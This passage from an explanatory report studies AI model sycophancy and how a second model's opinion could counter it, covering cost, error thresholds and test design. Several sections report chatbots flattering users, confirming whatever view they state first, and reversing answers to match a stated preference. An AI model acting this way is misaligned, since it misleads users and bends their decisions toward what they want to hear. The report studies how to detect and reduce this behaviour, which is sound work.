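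Researchers simulated 10,000 conversations, each 100 rounds long, at each level of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but significantly more common when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half the simulated users spiralled, because the chatbot confirmed whichever view they stated first.

Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but did not remove it. A fact chosen at random supports the false statement 40% of the time. If the chatbot can choose between two facts, at least one supports the false statement 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. Users who lean towards the false statement then hear true evidence that mostly supports it. Accurate source links also offer only limited protection, since an assistant can pick sources that support the user's view.

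The simulation also included informed users, who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often from its replies. They spiralled much less often, but when the chatbot could invent facts and 10–50% of its replies were sycophantic, they still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, they soon noticed the pattern and discounted the replies. They found sycophancy harder to detect when the chatbot selected true facts than when it invented them.

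Information therefore only partly helps a perfect reasoner. Real users are unlikely to do as well, and participants in the warning-label trial hardly changed their views. The model leaves out emotion, isolation and mental illness, so it can show how spirals are possible but not how common they are.

An experiment with real people supports part of this account. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers were even. After each guess, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. Only 5.9% of participants found the rule with the chatbot's default behaviour, and confidence rose about as much as with a deliberately sycophantic chatbot. The share rose to 14.1% when the sequences were chosen to contradict the participant's guess, and to 29.5% when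 they were random sequences of even numbers. The result comes from a single number puzzle, but it suggests that evidence gathered without regard to the user's view may be more useful than evidence picked to oppose it, so a second model should assess the question independently rather than set out to disagree.

### How far one dissent can move a user

A small calculation shows why timing matters. Suppose the user who cancelled dinner is 60% sure they did nothing wrong, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. They wrongly treat each agreement from the assistant as new evidence that triples the odds.

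| Stage | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| After one agreement | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| After two agreements | 13.5 to 1 | 93% |
| After three agreements | 40.5 to 1 | 98% |
| After three agreements and one dissent | 13.5 to 1 | 93% |

A dissenting second opinion of equal weight divides the odds by three. If it arrives after three rounds, the user is still 93% sure, but after the first round it lowers their confidence from 82% to 60%, and they may decide to ring the friend.

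But an early dissent does not protect a user who keeps chatting. Two further agreements would raise the belief from 60% to 93%, the same figure as before, because the order of the evidence doesn't affect this calculation. Early dissent helps if the user acts on it, or if it makes them take later agreement less seriously.

The mistake is giving an agreement a weight of 3 to 1. The correct weight depends on how much more often the assistant agrees with people who are right than with people who are wrong. Suppose it agrees with 90% of users who are right (an invented figure) and 51% of those who are wrong (the average Cheng and colleagues found on Reddit posts). The first agreement then has a weight of 0.90 / 0.51, or about 1.8 to 1, and should raise the user's belief from 60% to only 73%. Later agreements add almost nothing if the assistant is only repeating itself. A user who understood this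 would lower their belief from 98% to 73% without hearing any argument for the other side.

### Whether anyone can spot the flattery

Some users already check for sycophancy themselves. In the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues analysed, people looked for stock praise, asked about subjects they knew well, rephrased questions to see whether the answer changed, and compared ChatGPT's replies with those of Claude or Gemini. One user pretended to be somebody else. But these people chose to write about the problem, and a user who enjoys the assistant's support may never think to test it.

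A second model that reads only the reply may not notice the sycophancy either. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, then asked again after stating a preference for the opposite answer. The models reversed their answers in 5–56% of cases, and more capable models did so less often. Across all the models, the rate was 32% for questions about relationships and 13% for questions about health.

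A sycophantic reply can look like a sincere one. Jiang and colleagues then trained programs to recognise the reversed replies from their text alone. Given one reversed reply and one steady one, the best program would pick out the reversed one about 70% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Two general-purpose language models scored 54% and 59% without special training. A modern critic might do better on ordinary replies, because these two models were small and older, and the researchers had told the answering models not to mention the user's preference.

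Comparing two replies is more dependable than inspecting one. Naveed and Fain tested models by describing the same dispute from each person's side and counting how often a model cleared both people of blame. A product could run this check on the user's own dispute and show them both replies. If the model called the friend's reaction excessive in one reply and the user thoughtless in the other, the contrast would expose the flattery more concretely than a banner could. Nobody seems to have tested whether this changes people's minds.

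### What a second opinion should contain

No trial appears to have given users of a sycophantic assistant a second model's view, or the other person's perspective, and measured the effect on their judgement. The nearest work is ASIDE, a system Zhang and colleagues built for couples that replays an old text argument as a cartoon scene, with thought bubbles showing an AI's guesses about what each partner was feeling. The partners correct the bubbles separately and then watch the scene together. Ten couples tried it and described it as a way to step back from the argument and see where they had misread each other. The study had no comparison group, and the system needs both people to take part, which a chat product can rarely arrange. But a product can still let people correct an AI's guesses about their own feelings.

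For the cancelled dinner, the second model should receive a neutral account that does not reveal which of the two friends is asking. From the evidence above, its reply should contain:

- a reminder that it has heard only one side
- its view of the user's own part in the conflict, if the facts support one
- an important consideration that the assistant left out, such as how the friend may have felt, marked as a guess
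- any missing fact that would change its view
- a small step that would make sense whoever was right, such as a question to ask the friend.

The product can then address the reply to the user:

> A second model gave a different answer, based only on your side of the story. You had a good reason to rest, but cancelling an hour before a birthday dinner may well have hurt your friend. They might have felt that the evening didn't matter to you, though only they can say. It also matters whether you have cancelled before or they had already paid for anything. You could apologise for the short notice and ask how they felt.

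The tone can be warm, since a friendly style made no detectable difference in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. The reply also avoids saying that the friend is right, because a model that always sides with the absent person would be as unreliable as one that always sides with the user.

The product should show the reply early, ideally with the assistant's first supportive answer, and again if the user is about to do something hard to undo, such as sending an angry message or ending the friendship.

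If a user describes violence, threats or controlling behaviour, advice to apologise or see the other person's side could put the user in danger. The product should recognise these cases before it asks for a second opinion, and direct the user to specialist help instead. A user who seems to be losing touch with reality also needs help from people, since another chatbot's argument may only prolong the conversation.

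## Working out what a second opinion costs

Showing the second reply about the cancelled dinner would cost the company behind the product a cent or two. The user would spend about twenty seconds reading it, and an account of the friendship might go to another company. Such replies are worth showing only if they prevent enough bad decisions without spoiling too many good ones.

### Extra model calls

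Providers sell access to language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They charge one price for the text a model reads and a higher one for the text it writes. For an ordinary chat question, suppose that:

- a small model reads 4,000 tokens of conversation and writes a neutral question of 200 tokens
- the second model reads 300 tokens and writes 1,500, including any hidden reasoning
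- the small model reads 1,500 tokens of answers and writes 100 on whether they conflict.

The table gives the cost of 1,000 second opinions on these assumptions. The last column adds 20,000 tokens of web pages for each question, but not the search provider's fee.

| Second model | Price per million tokens (read / written) | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model, such as GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1.50 | $3.50 |
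| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $16 | $56 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $15 | $24 | $84 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $63 | $223 |

*Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) lists the small models' prices. The other prices come from two articles by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

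At a cent or two per answer, checking every answer with GPT-6.2 Sol would cost someone who asks 20 questions a day about $10 a month. Adding search would raise that to about $34. Perplexity's Pro subscription costs $20 a month, according to the research firm Sacra, so even checking without search would use up half of such a fee. Of the products described earlier, Perplexity's and Microsoft's are only for paying customers, while the French site is free but its users give it their data in return.

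Long research tasks cost dollars instead of cents. On the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index, Gemini 4 Neon cost an average of $6.44 each and Gemini 4 Carbon $7.76. Token prices alone don't predict these costs well, because some models write much more than others. According to Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon and GPT-6 Astra scored the same on the index, but Argon wrote 62,000 tokens per task and Astra 27,000. At standard prices, Argon cost $3.98 per task and Astra $3.26. Introductory discounts can also mislead. Google launched Carbon at half its standard price, but the discount was due to end on November 30.

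### Time, confidence and privacy

A second model answering independently can run at the same time as the first. At the speeds Artificial Analysis measured, Neon would write 1,500 tokens in about 14 seconds and Carbon in about 26. Restating the question and comparing the answers would add a few seconds. A critic takes longer because it can't start until the first answer is ready. The product can show the first answer immediately and add a warning later, but by then the user may have accepted the answer or acted on it. On serious subjects, it is better to withhold the first answer until the check finishes.

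The user's time spent reading a second opinion usually costs more than the computing. A second answer of 250 words takes about a minute to read. If the user's time is worth $15 an hour, that minute costs 25 cents, about 15 times the price of the GPT-6.2 Sol check. A 70-word notice takes less than 20 seconds. Lu and colleagues found that even one-line verdicts slightly slowed people's decisions in the film-review experiments when the peers often disagreed with the AI.

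Frequent disagreement can also damage an adviser's standing. *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty* (Shannon, 2026) describes an experiment in which people attended a stress-management session with a doctor simulated by a language model. They saw the doctor as lazier and less certain when an AI disagreed. A user who sees many mistaken warnings may similarly start to doubt the assistant's other answers, including the right ones.

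A second opinion can require users to give up some privacy, which has no market price. How much they give up depends largely on which second model the product uses. Microsoft says that when an organisation allows Claude in Microsoft's Researcher, Anthropic acts as a subprocessor, meaning it handles data on Microsoft's behalf. Microsoft's *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026), a notice to administrators, explains that the two features have no separate controls, so an organisation that allows Claude to generate reports gets both.

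Individual users have no administrator to decide for them, so a product should ask before it sends their personal questions to a second company. Restating the question helps, because the second company then receives a paragraph instead of the whole conversation. But the paragraph has to keep the facts that matter, such as the warfarin in the earlier example, and these are often the most sensitive. The product could instead use a second model from the same company. Hossain and colleagues found that errors overlapped about as much between models from different companies as among Google's Gemini models, so the product may lose little independence.

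### The break-even error rate

A second opinion prevents some users from adopting wrong answers and makes others reject right ones. The balance depends on four quantities:

- *w*, the share of first answers that are wrong
- *o*, the fall in over-reliance
- *u*, the rise in under-reliance
- *k*, the cost of adopting a wrong answer divided by the cost of rejecting a right one.

The benefit is *k* × *w* × *o* and the harm is (1 − *w*) × *u*. The feature therefore improves decisions when:

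*w* > *u* / (*u* + *k* × *o*)

Suppose a second opinion cuts over-reliance by 10 percentage points and raises under-reliance by 4. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 4 / 14, so the second opinion helps overall only if the first answer is wrong more than 28.6% of the time. If adopting a wrong answer is five times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the threshold is 4 / 54, or 7.4%. The next table gives the results for 1,000 questions.

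| First answers that are wrong | Wrong answers no longer adopted | Right answers newly rejected | Break-even value of *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 28 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 20 | 32 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 10 | 36 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 5 | 38 | 7.6 |
| 2% | 2 | 39 | 20 |

As assistants improve, the same feature becomes harder to justify. In the film-review experiment with the 77% peers, the changes of about 12 and 6 points imply a threshold error rate of 34%. The AI was wrong on 25% of the reviews, which fits the finding that accuracy didn't improve. If following a wrong verdict had been five times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the threshold would have been 9% and the same changes would have counted as a success.

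For the soup, *k* is high because throwing out good soup wastes a few dollars, while eating bad soup could cause days of illness. But sometimes rejecting right advice is worse. Suppose an assistant tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance, and a second model suggests rest. If rejecting right advice is five times as harmful as following wrong advice, *k* is 0.2 and the threshold rises to 67%. A designer should estimate *k* for each kind of advice, not for a whole subject such as health.

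These thresholds don't account for money or time. If 10% of first answers are wrong and every question gets a second answer that takes a minute to read, users would spend almost 17 hours reading second answers per 1,000 questions to prevent 10 wrong adoptions, or 100 minutes for each one prevented.

### Four ways to trigger a check

A designer can improve the balance by choosing when to run the second model and when to show its answer. The table compares four triggers over 1,000 questions, assuming that the assistant gets 100 wrong and that one question in ten is high-stakes. Using the earlier figures for correlated models, the two answers differ on 120 questions, including 70 of the assistant's 100 errors.

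| Trigger | Second-model calls | Second opinions that users see | Wrong first answers that the second model contradicts in front of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 1,000 | 1,000 | 70 |
| On request | about 160 | about 160 | 12 |
| High-stakes topics | 100 | 100 | 7 |
| Disagreement found in the background | 1,000 | 120 | 70 |

An always-on second opinion misses only the 30 errors that both models share. The company pays for every call, and every user spends time reading the second opinion, mostly to learn that the models agree. The first answer is wrong on 10% of the questions where the second opinion appears, well below the 28.6% threshold.

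A request button costs the company little and takes up the time of the users who press it. Users won't press it when they don't suspect an error, as with most flattering answers. The table's figures come from the film-review experiment, where participants with access to the 77% peers requested a second opinion on about 16% of all reviews and 17% of those the AI got wrong.

Checking only high-stakes topics works by raising *k*, which lowers the threshold. It misses serious errors in questions that look harmless, such as the soup question, which a program that sorts questions by subject could easily file under cooking. The company pays for few calls, but people with medical, legal or financial problems wait longer, and their most sensitive questions go to a second company.

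The background check raises *w* instead. The models disagree on 120 questions, and the first answer is wrong on 70 of them, or 58%. That is twice the 28.6% threshold, but the threshold also rises because people react more strongly to a visible disagreement. The drops of 24 and 20 points after a peer disagreed in the film-review experiment give a threshold of 45%, still below 58%. Over 1,000 questions, users would avoid about 17 wrong answers and reject 10 more right ones.

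This trigger misses the same 30 shared errors as the always-on version, and the company spends just as much on calls. Users have less to read, but their privacy is no better protected, because a second company still receives all 1,000 questions, including the 880 for which the user sees no second opinion.

For most assistants, a sensible compromise is to run the background check automatically on high-stakes topics, show only the disagreements, and offer a button for requesting a second opinion on everything else. The automatic checks would need about 100 calls per 1,000 questions, which would cost $1.60 at GPT-6.2 Sol's prices without search. The definition of "high-stakes" should be broad, since missing a check could seriously harm a user and extra calls cost little.

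### Evidence for selective checks

Calling a second model selectively also worked better in tests without human users. *GroundCascade* (2026) describes a system that locates items on a computer screen and calls a second model only for some requests. Making the same number of calls at random produced smaller average gains. On one benchmark, calling the second model every time the first had finished early lost six correct answers.

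More checking can also waste money. In one of the system's tests, selective calls to the second model helped produce 139 more correct answers than the better of the two models alone. A final step made another 595 calls, which corrected 70 wrong answers but made 75 correct answers wrong.

Disagreement between models is a useful trigger for a second opinion because a model can be confident and wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how surprising the first model's answer is to a second model, based on its wording. Sending only the surprising cases to the second model recovered a substantial part of the accuracy gap between the two models. The check could take little compute, because the second model reads the answer without writing one. But it would miss a popular misconception, such as the idea that boiling makes any soup safe, if the wording is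 just as predictable to the second model.

Which model gives the second opinion matters as much as when to ask for one. *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (2026), a study of programs that label text, found that a second model's accuracy on the items the first got wrong predicted how much it would help. A company should therefore pay for a more expensive second model only if it gets more of those items right.

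### When the second opinion repeats the mistake

No trigger based on disagreement can catch an error that every model makes. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured how often four models from different companies all gave the same wrong answer. The rate was zero on two sets of competition mathematics questions, 3% on graduate-level science and 14.3% on a broad test of knowledge with ten options per question. The last test was hard for the models, whose most common answer was right only 46% of the time.

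Even when models are accurate, many of their remaining errors can be shared. On school mathematics problems, the most common answer among four models was wrong on 2.7% of questions, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 1.4%. The models therefore showed no disagreement on about half of the panel's mistakes, though errors in the answer key may explain some of these.

Telling users that the two models agree can make mistakes that both models make seem more credible. In the 1,000-question example, the models agree on 850 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Suppose the message "A second model gave the same answer" makes users 5 percentage points more likely to accept either kind. They would accept about 42 more right answers and one or two more wrong ones, so the message would do net harm only if *k* were above 28.

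The balance is worse for questions that invite flattery. If both models told hopeful users what they wanted to hear on 200 of 1,000 questions and agreed on the right answer to 700, the line would do more harm than good at any *k* above 3.5. The 5 points are a guess, because the film-review and panel experiments gave conflicting evidence on whether agreement makes people trust advice more.

Telling users that two models agree can also keep them from making a better check. A user who was about to look up a food-safety agency's advice may stop after reading that the models agree. The product should therefore not report agreement on questions where *k* is high or the user has revealed the answer they want.

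A second model that guesses can disagree with a correct answer or agree with a wrong one. Artificial Analysis found that when the models did not know the answer to a factual question, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time and GPT-6.2 Sol 55%. The product can reduce both problems by letting the second model reply that it doesn't know, and showing no second opinion in those cases.

### Paying for a better first answer

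The money spent on a second opinion could instead buy a better assistant. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, compared these two uses with 48 pairs of models on mathematics, knowledge, coding and reasoning. In each pair, one model answered and the other reviewed the answer and wrote the final version. The models then swapped roles, which gave 96 combinations.

Review often raised accuracy well above that of the first model alone. When Qwen3-8B reviewed the weaker Llama-3.1-8B's answers on mathematics, accuracy rose by 33.2 points. But Qwen3-8B working alone was 6.4 points more accurate than the pair. Only 9 of the 96 combinations beat the stronger model alone. The next table gives the averages, with compute measured as model size multiplied by the number of tokens.

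| Use of the two models | Cost compared with the stronger model alone | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger model reviews the weaker one's answer | 2.8 times | −3.0 points |
| The weaker model reviews the stronger one's answer | 2.6 times | −1.6 points |
| Both answer separately and a small program chooses | 1.9 times | +1.2 points |

Reviewers did badly because they followed the answer they were reviewing. On questions that the stronger model could solve alone and the weaker one could not, the stronger model's review ended with the right answer only 40% of the time. Asking the reviewer to commit to its own answer first did not help when the other model's answer was already in the prompt. So a critic that answers first, as recommended earlier, needs a separate call that leaves out the other model's answer.

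The models were small by current standards, and most ran without extended reasoning, so the figures may not apply to the latest assistants. But the same pattern appears in a coding test that Zhang and Shrestha cite. Claude's review raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 71.6% to 89.7%, while Claude alone achieved 91.4%. If the second model is clearly stronger, the product should use it as the assistant.

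A rough calculation shows how much more accurate the assistant would have to be to match the benefit of a second opinion. Showing disagreements in the earlier example prevents about 17 wrong adoptions and adds 10 wrongful rejections per 1,000 questions, a net gain of 7 right decisions. If users follow 80% of wrong answers and reject 15% of right ones, as in the first section's table, reducing the assistant's error rate from 10% to 9% would produce almost the same gain. If *k* is 5, the error rate would have to fall to about 8% to match the check.

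Upgrading the assistant's model can cost more than having a second model check its answers. If the assistant reads 4,000 tokens and writes 1,500 for each reply, moving from GPT-6.2 Sol to Astra adds about $69 per 1,000 answers, while a check by Gemini 4 Neon adds $24. A higher price doesn't guarantee fewer errors on a particular product's questions. The best model also changes quickly. Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' main index on October 28 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), and Franzen reported less than two weeks later that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken it.

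An upgrade helps users who ignore warnings, adds nothing to read and doesn't require a second company. But it doesn't show users which answers they should still doubt. The cheapest improvement may be an instruction to put accuracy before agreement, which worked well in Naveed and Fain's test. A company should try that before it pays for a second model to correct the first one's flattery.

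## Testing whether the feature works

Most published figures on how much over-reliance and under-reliance change come from tasks simpler than conversation with an assistant, so a company should measure both changes with its own product.

### Choose the decision and collect real answers

A test should focus on a specific decision the feature is meant to improve, such as whether to eat food left out overnight, because a goal like "more critical thinking" gives testers nothing to count. Before collecting data, testers should write down the main outcome, the smallest change that would matter, and *k*, the relative harm of adopting a wrong answer.

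Testers can then gather questions from consenting users, run them through the product with its normal settings, and have experts mark the assistant's answers as right or wrong. They should also save the second model's answers, the critic's comments and the links at this stage, so that everyone in a group sees the same material and the testers know in advance where the models disagree.

### Keep the error rate realistic

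People adjust to the errors they see during a test. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five had failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who has watched an assistant fail half the time may welcome a second opinion that users of a more accurate assistant would ignore.

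An unrealistic error rate can also make the scores hard to interpret. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) had 125 undergraduates each check ten solutions to school mathematics problems, nine of which contained a deliberate mistake. Students judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly with the best interface and 73.5% with plain text, but anyone who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%. The study partly guarded against this by also asking students to identify the faulty step, which they did 85.2% of the time with the best interface and 66.1% with plain text. With only one correct solution per student, the study provided little evidence about whether the interfaces made people reject correct solutions.

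*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and in those cases the accuracy of even the most experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. Sánchez points out that the simulated AI was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but it doesn't measure how much this happens in routine screening.

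If an assistant is wrong 10% of the time, a session of 20 questions should contain about two wrong answers. Testers who need more errors could raise the rate to 20% and not tell participants which answers were right. When participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues didn't get that feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference to their reliance. Testing a smaller group at the true error rate would show whether the higher rate had changed the result.

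### Add seeded errors

If the assistant makes mistakes at a realistic rate, testers may not find enough of them on the subject they care about. They can add seeded errors, which are wrong answers placed in the test on purpose, and count how many people adopt them.

Airports already test security staff in this way. Their scanners project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real bags, then notify the screener that it was a test. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at one European airport. Screeners who spotted more of the projected items also did better in covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint. How well people catch seeded errors can therefore predict how well they catch real ones.

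However, screeners caught a smaller share of the smuggled items than of the projected ones, so results on the projected items overstated how well the screeners would do. Their scores on projected items also rose over four years, possibly because they had come to recognise the images. A seeded answer should match the assistant's usual length, tone and confidence. Testers can show a mixture of seeded and natural mistakes to a few people who won't take part in the trial, then rewrite any seeded ones that those people identify as artificial.

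Tests that use seeded errors overstate how much a second opinion helps. The second model will nearly always contradict a false answer invented by a tester, but it will catch fewer natural errors because models often make the same mistakes. Suppose it contradicts 95% of seeded errors and 70% of natural ones. If people change their behaviour only when the models disagree, a 10-point fall in over-reliance on seeded errors corresponds to a fall of about 7 points on natural errors (10 × 70 / 95). Testers should report results for the two kinds of error separately.

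Some seeded answers should leave out a crucial warning instead of stating something false. Sánchez describes a study of ten breast-screening readers who found 71% of a set of cancers without AI but only 39% with an AI tool that had failed to flag them. Others should agree with a mistaken belief the participant has been asked to imagine holding, since flattery is one of the faults the feature is meant to correct.

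Researchers should insert deliberate errors only in test sessions, never in the live product. They should tell participants beforehand that some answers may be wrong, and give them the correct answers before they leave.

### Assign people to comparison groups

Testers should randomly assign people, not individual questions, to the different designs. Someone who sees a warning on one question may become more careful on the next, which would make a comparison between questions less reliable. The control group sees only the first answer. Each other group in the table helps rule out a different explanation for any improvement.

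| What the group gets besides the first answer | Compare with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| A delay as long as reading a second opinion takes | First answer alone | The effect of extra time to think |
| A second sample from the same model | Delay | The effect of reading another answer, even one with little new information |
| A different model's answer | Second sample | What a different model adds |
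| A critic's comment | Different model's answer | Whether commenting on the first answer works better than answering separately |
| Source links | Delay | What the sources add beyond a pause |

A company that leaves out the delay group could credit its second model with an improvement that a ten-second pause would have produced. Leaving out the second sample could lead it to pay another company for a benefit that users would get from reading any two answers.

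The replies should be similar in length, and the different model should be about as accurate as the first. Even then, the different model will contradict the first answer more often than a second sample from the first model will. Testers can compare the groups on questions where both the different model and the second sample contradict the first answer, to find out whether people also respond differently to the content of the different model's answers.

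A company that can run only three groups should keep the first-answer-only, second-sample and different-model groups. If it is also considering a more accurate assistant, it should test that in a separate group.

### Measure what people do

The main outcome should be the participant's final choice, with a small payment for getting it right. Researchers can also collect ratings of trust or usefulness, but a recent study of advice on donations shows that these are a poor substitute.

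In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The researchers carried out the winner's decision, so the choice could cost the winner money.

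| Measure | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing the advice was (1–7) | 5.01 | 3.45 | – |
| How trustworthy the adviser was (1–7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| How much the advice changed their mind, by their own account | 2.92 | 2.43 | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

The differences in trustworthiness and convincingness ratings were large (*d* = 0.92 and 0.91), but donations did not differ significantly. People who had talked to the AI also reported that the advice had changed their minds more. A company that measured only ratings would have concluded that the AI was a much more influential adviser.

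The study doesn't show that advice had no effect. Its Bayes factor for AI advice against no advice was 2.37, so the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if there was no effect as under the alternative the researchers tested. The reported confidence intervals imply that AI advice could have lowered the average donation by up to about £10 or raised it by up to about £1. A study three or four times as large might have found a modest drop.

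The donation study also shows why testers should collect answers from real conversations, where a model's advice can differ greatly from its answer to a single question. When Maier and colleagues put the donation question directly to the model, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations with participants, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested.

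Comments people make during a task can mislead testers too. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) recorded people thinking aloud as they looked up information in databases, and found that their positive remarks did not reliably predict right answers.

To calculate RAIR and RSR, testers also need the answer each person gave before getting the advice. Asking for that answer may make people defend it, so testers could ask only a random half of each group and check whether the other half behaves differently.

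### Separate better judgement from general doubt

A second opinion can lower over-reliance by helping people recognise wrong answers or by making them doubt every answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two. Berger and colleagues used it to analyse the advice experiments described earlier, with two measures:

- Discrimination: *d′* = *z*(share of right advice followed) − *z*(share of wrong advice followed)
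- Bias: *c* = −½ × [*z*(share of right advice followed) + *z*(share of wrong advice followed)]

The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means people are better at telling right advice from wrong. A positive *c* means they tend to reject advice, and a negative *c* means they tend to accept it.

The percentages that Lu and colleagues' film-review experiment implied for a typical participant make a useful example.

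| What participants saw | Followed right AI verdicts | Followed wrong AI verdicts | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI verdict only | 87% | 79% | 0.32 | −0.97 |
| AI verdict and a disagreeing peer (77% group) | 67% | 55% | 0.31 | −0.28 |

The peer's disagreement changed *c* a great deal but left *d′* almost the same. A tester who reported only the 24-point fall in over-reliance would have missed this. Overall accuracy can also hide such a shift. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people's decisions were about equally good with different designs, but those who received recommendations needed less evidence before deciding.

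The two measures also help a designer choose a remedy. In the hotel-review data that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was far more accurate than people, who could have done much better just by accepting more of its advice. People were slightly more accurate than the AI on book reviews, so to improve substantially they would have needed to become much better at telling when the AI was wrong.

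*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same distinction in terms of lost accuracy or money. It defines the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person follows the AI. It then compares the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who can choose only between the person's own answer and the AI's.

The invented table in the first section shows how this works:

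1. The users and the assistant disagreed 20 times, and the assistant was right in 15 of those cases. An ideal chooser who always knew which answer was right would score 45 out of 50, or 90%.
2. The users followed the assistant in 12 of the 20 disagreements. An ideal chooser limited to 12 would pick 12 of the 15 cases where it was right and score 42 out of 50, or 84%.
3. The users scored 36 out of 50, or 72%.

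The users therefore lost 6 points by following the assistant too seldom (the reliance loss) and another 12 by following it in the wrong cases (the discrimination loss). By this definition they under-relied on the assistant, even though they accepted 80% of its wrong answers. Nobody could always know which answer was right, so 90% is an upper limit. But the calculation suggests that giving these users better reasons to choose between the answers would help more than changing how much they trust the assistant in general.

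Guo and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions. The original researchers had suggested that explanations did not help because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance far less than following it in the wrong cases. The method can also weight outcomes by how bad they are, so a tester can include *k* in the score.

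### How many people to recruit

Suppose testers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 70% to 60%, with the usual 5% significance threshold. The number of independent responses they need in each group is:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.7 and *p*₂ = 0.6, this gives about 353 responses per group. Ten responses from one person carry less information than responses from ten people, because a trusting person will tend to accept one wrong answer after another. If each person gives *m* responses, and the correlation between them is *ρ*, testers should multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. If each person sees ten wrong answers and the correlation is 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and each group needs 353 × 2.8 / 10, or about 99 people.

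The harm can be harder to detect because it is often smaller. To detect a rise in under-reliance from 10% to 14%, testers need about 1,032 independent responses per group, or 289 people who each see ten right answers. A trial with 99 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit but about a 37% chance of detecting the harm. If the two results were independent, about half of such trials would report the benefit and miss the harm. Sánchez observes that medical trials of AI usually have enough participants to detect a benefit but seldom enough to detect a harm.

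The next table applies the same formulas to other designs.

| Questions per person | Wrong answers | Right answers | People per group to detect the benefit | People per group to detect the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 99 | 289 |
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 99 | 227 |
| 20 | 2 | 18 | 212 | 252 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 353 | 298 |

The third design is a good choice for an assistant that is right 90% of the time. It has a realistic error rate, a session of reasonable length and almost equal requirements for detecting benefit and harm. With all six groups, it would need about 1,500 people, or more if the testers correct for making several comparisons.

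The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. The airport data imply a correlation of only about 0.02 between a screener's results on two images, which would reduce the number of people needed from 99 to 42. A correlation of 0.4 would raise it to 162. A pilot test with the product's own users would give a better estimate. It should use many different wrong answers, since a result from two seeded errors may apply only to those two.

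Ignoring the correlation makes chance differences look like real ones. With ten responses per person and a correlation of 0.2, a test that treats every response as independent will produce a "significant" difference in about 24% of trials where the feature does nothing, instead of the intended 5%. Testers can avoid this by calculating one score per person or using a statistical model that groups responses by person.

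Very small trials often can't show whether even a large difference is real. Ipeirotis and Zheng compared ten people who queried databases in plain English with ten who wrote the code themselves. The plain-English group got 46% of the queries right and the other group 64%, but with so few people, the 18-point gap could be due to chance.

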